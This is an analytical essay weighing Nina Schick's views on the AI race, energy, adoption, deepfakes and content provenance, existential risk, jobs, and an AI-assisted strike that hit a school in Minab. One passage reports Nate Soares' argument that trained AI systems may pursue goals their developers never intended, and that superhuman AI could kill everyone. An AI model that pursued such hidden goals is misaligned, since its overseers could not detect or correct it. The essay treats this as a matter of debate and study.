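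Schick sees America's answer as partnership between government and business, as in the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the early days of Silicon Valley. She has largely given up on Europe. She says the European Union's 27 states have neither China's top-down direction nor America's bottom-up drive, and she contrasts American spending with the EU's €1 billion "Apply AI" scheme. The comparison is unfair because Apply AI pays for adoption, which she considers the decisive contest, and the EU has a separate plan, InvestAI, to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres. Still, much of that money is not yet secured and the total would be spread over years, so Europe remains far behind even when InvestAI is counted.

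Schick told O'Reilly that Britain has talent and good AI companies but cannot scale them because its electricity costs too much. She put the British industrial price at five or six times the American or Chinese one. In official British comparisons for 2023, it was about four times the American price, which is still a serious handicap for data centres. She blames governments that pursued decarbonisation as a "moral strategy" without an industrial one, and recommends using the remaining North Sea oil and gas and building Rolls-Royce-designed small modular reactors.

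Expensive electricity is less of a handicap for those who only use AI. A British hospital can run its software on servers in Norway, and if wide use matters more than building models, as Schick says, the quality of the hospital's management may matter more than the price of electricity in Britain. She would presumably reply that a country which imports its intelligence can be cut off. That is a good reason to want some capacity at home, but it is an argument about security, which she tends to conflate with her argument about growth.

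She calls energy the "number one constraint" on deployment, and in some places it is, because a grid connection can take years. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) expects all data centres, whether they run AI or not, to use just under 3% of the world's electricity by 2030. The Harry Walker Agency, which books her talks, suggests that AI alone could take 20% by then. Energy is also not the obvious bottleneck everywhere. China has plenty of electricity but, by Schick's own account, too little compute. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to more expensive memory chips. In October, Microsoft trimmed its budget because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

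"Winning" is also hard to define. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that governments and companies are racing without a clear idea of what victory would look like or what returns it would bring. Schick at least offers two answers, but they have different implications. If deployment decides the outcome, Europe could still win without leading models.

### Is it a bubble?

Schick answers talk of a bubble by citing Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who says the greater risk is investing too little. Pichai said this to investors in July 2024 about his own company, which could use spare capacity elsewhere in its business. He may well be right about Google, but if every company reasons this way, together they can build far more than customers will pay for, even though none of them made a foolish choice.

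The strain of AI spending on company finances was visible by autumn 2026. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the four companies were spending nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Fitzgerald calculated that their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, had fallen 70% in a year to $62 billion. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, though one day's losses prove little.

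There is also evidence on the other side. Google's cloud revenue grew by 63% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Customers are clearly buying, but some of the biggest are AI laboratories, whose spending relies heavily on investors' money.

Data centres will be a less durable legacy than the railways built during the British mania of the 1840s. Some people who worry about a bubble take comfort from that episode, because the country kept its railways even though many investors were ruined. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, while the buildings can last up to forty. If demand arrives ten years late, most of what these companies are buying now will be scrap. Schick's case therefore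 depends on timing more than Pichai's remark suggests.

### How fast AI spreads

Schick thinks AI will probably spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, because it is becoming capable and cheap at the same time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. A hospital, for example, has to test a tool and train its staff before using it, and will do this slowly because mistakes can kill patients. They also note that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

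Their main historical example is electricity, which is also Schick's favourite comparison, and it weakens her case. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. Productivity rose only after they had rearranged whole factories around small motors, long after cheap power became available.

Schick concedes more of this than her keynotes suggest. She told Nielson that "we're way early", that AI was not yet causing mass layoffs, and that she agreed with a Lockheed Martin executive who says it isn't "magical pixie dust". She differs from Narayanan and Kapoor over the cause of the delay. She thinks large gains depend on intelligence becoming cheap and abundant, while they think the gains depend on organisations changing.

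Events in 2026 offer a weak test of this. Models became much better and cheaper during the year, which on her view should speed up adoption. The growth in cloud revenue fits that, as do smaller signs, such as S&P Global's report that Alphabet's finance team uses agents to reconcile charges and pay invoices. But a company can buy a great deal of computing without reorganising anything, as factory owners once bought motors. Better models don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they never claimed that laboratory progress would be slow. The two sides would disagree most about hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences, and cloud sales are very weak evidence of adoption there.

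### Cheap and open models

Cheap models support Schick's forecast about price but weaken her claims about ownership. In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach (2025) argues that even if AGI arrives by 2028, several companies will probably reach it at about the same time and compete the price down towards the cost of running it, so most of the value will go to users. He notes that GPT-4's large lead in March 2023 lasted about six months. But he thinks a company with infrastructure, models and distribution is more likely to keep some of the value than one that relies on having the best model. Schick says much the same about Google.

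Anyone can download and run an open model. Many are small enough for an organisation's own servers or even a laptop, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and they let users keep their data at home. The paper treats this as an advantage for China, whose laboratories release many of them. The blog post *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* adds that customers have little technical reason to stay with one supplier and that open technology nearly always wins as infrastructure. "Nearly always" is too strong, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google built very profitable clouds partly out of open software. Still, no foreign supplier can switch off a model that a government has downloaded, and Schick's picture of everyone building on American infrastructure barely accounts for this.

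An open model still needs chips and electricity, and a large one serving a whole country needs a great deal of both. Open models therefore do little to weaken her point about physical industry, but they make it less certain who profits. The money may go more to whoever controls the scarcest part than to the cloud companies whose spending she cites. In 2026 that could mean Nvidia, Taiwan's chip factories or the makers of memory chips, and the last two are largely outside the United States.

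## How she weighs opportunity against risk

Schick has continued to warn about AI, but the danger that worries her most has changed. In 2023 it was that people would lose trust in everything they saw online, and in 2025 it was that criminals and hostile states would use AI as a weapon. By January 2026 she thought the biggest risk for democracies was failing to use AI. The table compares her RSA essay and her interview with Astorga (both 2023), her interview with TechInformed (2025), and her 2026 conversations with Geoff Nielson of Info-Tech Research Group and Luke O'Reilly of the New Statesman.

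| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted information | "The core risk to democracy" | Deepfake pornography as an early warning | An old worry that "is playing out" |
| Deliberate misuse | Fraud and disinformation | The most immediate danger | Mentioned briefly |
| Machines beyond human control | One line on AGI | Less pressing than misuse | Not discussed |
| Lost jobs | AI mostly assists skilled workers | Not discussed | Mass layoffs "almost inevitably" |
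| Falling behind | Not discussed | Early adopters gain a growing lead | The biggest risk for democracies |

Some of this reflects what people asked her. The RSA essay was about democracy, and TechInformed's article is short. But Nielson asked her an open question about how she balanced excitement against fear, and she brought up deepfakes mainly to explain how she entered the field, then turned to scientific discovery.

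Payment for artists came up in 2023 but not in the later interviews. Schick told Astorga that artists' lawsuits against the makers of image generators would probably fail, because nobody can trace an output back to particular training images. The artists were also complaining that companies had copied their work to train the models, and that claim doesn't depend on tracing outputs. Schick also asked what new arrangement might pay artists.

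### The liar's dividend and political deepfakes

Schick thinks deepfakes can harm a democracy without fooling anyone, because the more common they become, the easier it is to dismiss a real video as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2018. If one damaging clip in 100 is fake, a denial is almost certainly a lie. If 30 in 100 are fake, a viewer who knows nothing else has to take the denial seriously, even if fact-checkers caught all 30.

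Simon, Altay and Mercier reply in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that the tactic doesn't depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes. They think partisanship and prior trust in the speaker matter more than whether a fake is technically plausible. Experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, which Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), also count against Schick's version. False claims of misinformation helped politicians when people read about the scandal, but generally not when they saw a video, which is the case Schick worries about most. The result for video could change as people see more good fakes.

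Simon and colleagues also doubt that AI will do much for ordinary political lies. Misinformation is already plentiful and easy to produce, and most people see little of it, so demand limits its spread more than supply does. Making it more convincing wouldn't help much either, because AI can also improve reliable news. They cite an estimate that the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misinformation than for reliable news to give misinformation the advantage. Personalised lies still have to reach their targets, which costs more than writing them.

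The 2024 elections mostly bore out earlier doubts about the danger of deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 cases of AI use from elections around the world. They found that half had no deceptive purpose, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Schick's best example in the RSA essay is a 2022 deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, which she acknowledges failed quickly. Her argument that it might have been devastating at a worse moment is fair but speculative. Most of the evidence against her, however, comes from rich democracies with strong news media.

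A fraudster needs only one victim, who isn't looking for false information, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which all the colleagues were deepfakes. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

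In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, puts sexual imagery and voice scams among the biggest current harms from deepfakes. Someone cloned Farid's voice to question a lawyer about a sensitive case. He wants to hold the companies that build, host and process payments for deepfake tools liable, because chasing individual images is hopeless when anyone can make 100 more in 30 seconds. Schick identified these harms early but was less successful in predicting that politics would suffer most.

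### Why she prefers provenance to detection

Schick gives two reasons for expecting detection to fail. The first is that no single detector works on everything, and generators keep improving until they beat the detectors. The second is that if nearly all content contains some AI, as her 90% forecast implies, detecting it reveals very little. The second reason applies even to a perfect detector, but only if it looks for any use of AI. A bank that wants to know whether a customer's face on a video call is real has a narrower question, and the answer would be useful however much AI other content contains.

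Farid thinks detection can work on live calls. A criminal on a call has to produce the fake in real time, whereas someone making a file can spend all day improving it. The hard part is avoiding false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 calls are fake, a detector that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls will raise about 100 false alarms, and staff will soon ignore it. Farid's company sells detection, and Schick advises Truepic, which sells authentication, so each recommends the approach their business depends on.

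Schick's alternative is content provenance, a verifiable record attached to a piece of media of where it came from and how it was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains the main open standard. It works like this:

1. A camera or program records facts about a file, such as the device, the time and whether AI generated it.
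2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record and keeps a reference to the earlier one.
5. A viewer's app recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted issuers. It can then display the file's history.

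In the RSA essay, Schick wrote that such a marker "cannot be removed or faked". Faking a signature is very hard without the key, but removing the record is easy. A screenshot produces a new file without it, and many websites strip it from uploads. Developers can add an invisible watermark that helps software find the lost record, though people can damage watermarks too. Devices can also sign things they shouldn't. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture from elsewhere, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

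A valid provenance record also doesn't make a picture truthful, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Schick accepts this, comparing provenance to a food label and calling adjudicating the truth "a fool's errand". She doesn't address the more awkward possibility that provenance increases the liar's dividend. If people come to expect a record, a soldier filmed committing a crime could cast doubt on the video by pointing out that the witness's old phone didn't attach one.

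Those who make media have adopted provenance records faster than those who distribute it. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every photo taken with its camera app, and OpenAI attached C2PA records to videos from its Sora app. But when the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight platforms that October, only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, and only in a description they had to click to open. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave AI companies until August 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form, and a California law of 2025 gave large platforms until January 2027 to show provenance data to users. Schick warned in 2023 that signing content would achieve little unless people could see the result, and so far she has been right.

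### Existential risk and misuse

The "existential" risk in Schick's 2020 book was a risk to democracy. She treated superhuman machines as a separate, later danger. The RSA essay defines AGI as the point at which machines "take over as they become smarter than humans", and adds that "we are not there – yet". In 2025 a TechInformed reporter paraphrased her as saying that global debate had focused on hypothetical extinction, while the more immediate dangers came from people. In her own words, a bad actor can use AI to "supercharge your ability to do harm", and "we need AI to defend against AI".

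This remedy seems inconsistent with her view that detectors can't keep up. It makes more sense in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a vulnerability first can fix it permanently, whereas a deepfake detector has to be updated for every new generator. She also asked for ways to see where an AI system's data came from and verify how it reached a decision.

Putting human misuse first, as Schick does, is no reason to set aside the risk of extinction, because the two are hard to separate. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. He agrees with Schick that it isn't machines escaping control, but he considers the danger from people an existential risk. Someone who used AI to design a pandemic would be the kind of bad actor she describes, and could kill billions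 of people.

Other researchers worry mainly about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds a machine better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He reasons partly from the premise that developers grow AI more than they build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's answers score well. Nobody writes down the system's goals or can reliably determine what they are afterwards, so a good score doesn't prove that it has the goals its developers wanted.

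Schick doesn't address this argument in the RSA essay or in the four interviews compared above. She came close to a mild version of it in Gold's podcast episode *Racially Diverse Nazis*, which covers Google's Gemini. In 2024, after Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, it drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Google didn't intend this, but it was hardly a sign of a hidden goal. Schick may well have discussed the larger problem elsewhere, perhaps with Sam Harris, who has warned about superintelligence for years.

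The omission matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023, because she now expects machines to be better than humans within decades. When Nielson asked about risk, Schick compared the technology to the old question of whether people are good or bad. That comparison works only if the technology does what its user wants, and a machine better than humans might not.

### Regulation and the race

In 2023 Schick told Astorga that AI "needs to be regulated", and that governments must work very closely with the companies developing it. In 2025 she still described verification as essential for regulation. Her 2026 praise for public-private partnership is consistent with these views, but the purpose she gives for the partnership has changed. In 2023 she wanted governments and companies to reduce the harm from AI while gaining its benefits. Speaking with Nielson, she praised their cooperation as a way to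 secure American prosperity and power.

She also told him that the biggest risk for democracies is "that they don't use these technologies" to rebuild their prosperity and security. Her argument, with its unstated steps filled in, goes roughly like this:

1. Very powerful AI will exist within the coming decades.
2. It will largely determine which countries are rich and which can defend themselves.
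3. China's government is determined to lead in it, and nobody can stop the change.
4. A democracy that becomes poor and weak will struggle to protect its freedoms.
5. Failing to use AI is therefore the biggest risk that democracies face.

These premises show at most that falling behind is dangerous. Calling it the "biggest" risk requires comparing it with the dangers of using AI. Feldstein and colleagues (2026) write in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the technology lets authoritarian leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, though it also helps activists organise and expose corruption. An elected government could buy the same surveillance tools. Speakers at the re:publica festival in Berlin made nearly the opposite case to Schick's, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Authoritarian AI dystopia poses existential threat to democracy if left unchallenged*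 (2026). They warned that embracing generative AI uncritically hides the power it gives to a few technology owners. Schick told Nielson that this power would cause a "toxic" political debate, but she didn't weigh it against the risk of falling behind.

Schick dreads a future in which people are "entertained to death" by AI friends, and wants the technology to serve prosperity and security instead. That standard rules out some trivial uses but easily allows surveillance, since governments usually justify it as security.

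Premise 3 is that the race is unavoidable, but some people are trying to end it. David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's government institute on AI risk and has named his organisation Evitable, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. Olsson argues in *AI är det nya geopolitiska vapnet* ("AI is the new geopolitical weapon") that slowing down without an agreement with China would create other dangers. The two positions are compatible if China would sign an agreement that others could check.

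If AI is a heavy industry, as Schick describes it, inspection might be feasible. Inspectors could look for the enormous data centres, scarce chips and large amounts of electricity that the most powerful models would need. They couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded, but they might limit the next generation.

A country could also use today's AI widely in its hospitals and tax offices while supporting limits on superintelligence. Schick's claim is about using AI, and she thinks deployment matters more than having the best model. On that reading, much of her claim holds despite Krueger's objection, but it gives little support to a race to build ever more powerful systems.

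### Work and wealth

Schick told Nielson in January 2026 that companies blaming AI for layoffs were using it as an excuse, as they had once used McKinsey. But she thought mass layoffs would come "almost inevitably", especially in knowledge work. She expected average workers to suffer most and skilled, curious ones to achieve more. She also said there might eventually be more jobs overall, and that data-centre builders already couldn't find enough electricians and engineers.

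Her view that AI had not yet caused mass layoffs still looked about right in autumn 2026. Call centres are among the workplaces most exposed to chatbots, and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment there was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2% a year. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The industry association in the Philippines says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

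Job losses from AI may show up as reduced hiring rather than mass layoffs, though. Call centres lose so many staff each year that they can shrink by 2% just by hiring fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports signs of this in American payroll data. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers had held steady. Schick's forecast has no date, so a few more years without mass layoffs wouldn't refute it.

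She advises people to own assets. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI infrastructure, she reasons, people should become owners, and Americans can easily buy shares in the listed companies that build it. This is sensible for someone with savings, but the people most likely to need the hedge mostly can't afford it. A worker on $50,000 a year who wanted to replace that wage by drawing 4% a year from investments would need $1.25 million. About 58% of American families owned any shares in 2022, including through pension accounts, according to the Federal Reserve, and the poorer half of households owned only about 1% of the total.

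Owning AI shares may also fail to protect workers when they need it. If competition passes most of AI's value on to customers, a worker could lose a job to AI and see those shares fall too.

Schick asks how to distribute the gains "among society", but the only means she names are investing and financial literacy. Nicholas (2026), in *The future will not be agreed upon, but it will be shared*, argues that AI will be legitimate only if people share in its prosperity through ownership, earnings and affordable prices. Governments could pursue that with a public fund that holds shares for every citizen, or with taxes on profits. Without something like this, Schick's advice mainly protects people who are already fairly safe.

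### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In an interview published on 23 March, Schick told O'Reilly that it was "the first AI war". The word "first" is debatable, because she also mentioned AI software in Ukraine and Venezuela. She said that AI had made the "kill chain", the process of gathering data, understanding it and acting on it, "unbelievably accurate". But she also called the strategy "very risky" and said the strikes had killed so many Iranian leaders that nobody was left to negotiate with. Civilian deaths don't come up in the published interview.

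An American strike had hit a school in the city of Minab at the start of the war, killing about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The deaths were publicly known well before her interview appeared, but much of the reporting on the causes came later. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

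It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed to the strike. The Maven targeting system, which Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. If the records were out of date, people might have chosen the same target without AI.

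Even so, the case shows a risk that Schick leaves out of her praise. A missile can land exactly where its operators aim it and still destroy a school, if the building is mislabeled in their records. Working faster leaves less time to catch such mistakes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. With 100 teams checking them, each would have a little over two hours per target, and if 1% of the records were wrong, ten strikes would hit the wrong place.

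Schick had set a better test a year earlier, when she told TechInformed that people should be able to see where an AI system's data came from and verify how it made a decision. She could not have applied that test to Minab in March 2026 because the military had not published the evidence, so she had good reason to be more cautious about calling the strikes accurate.
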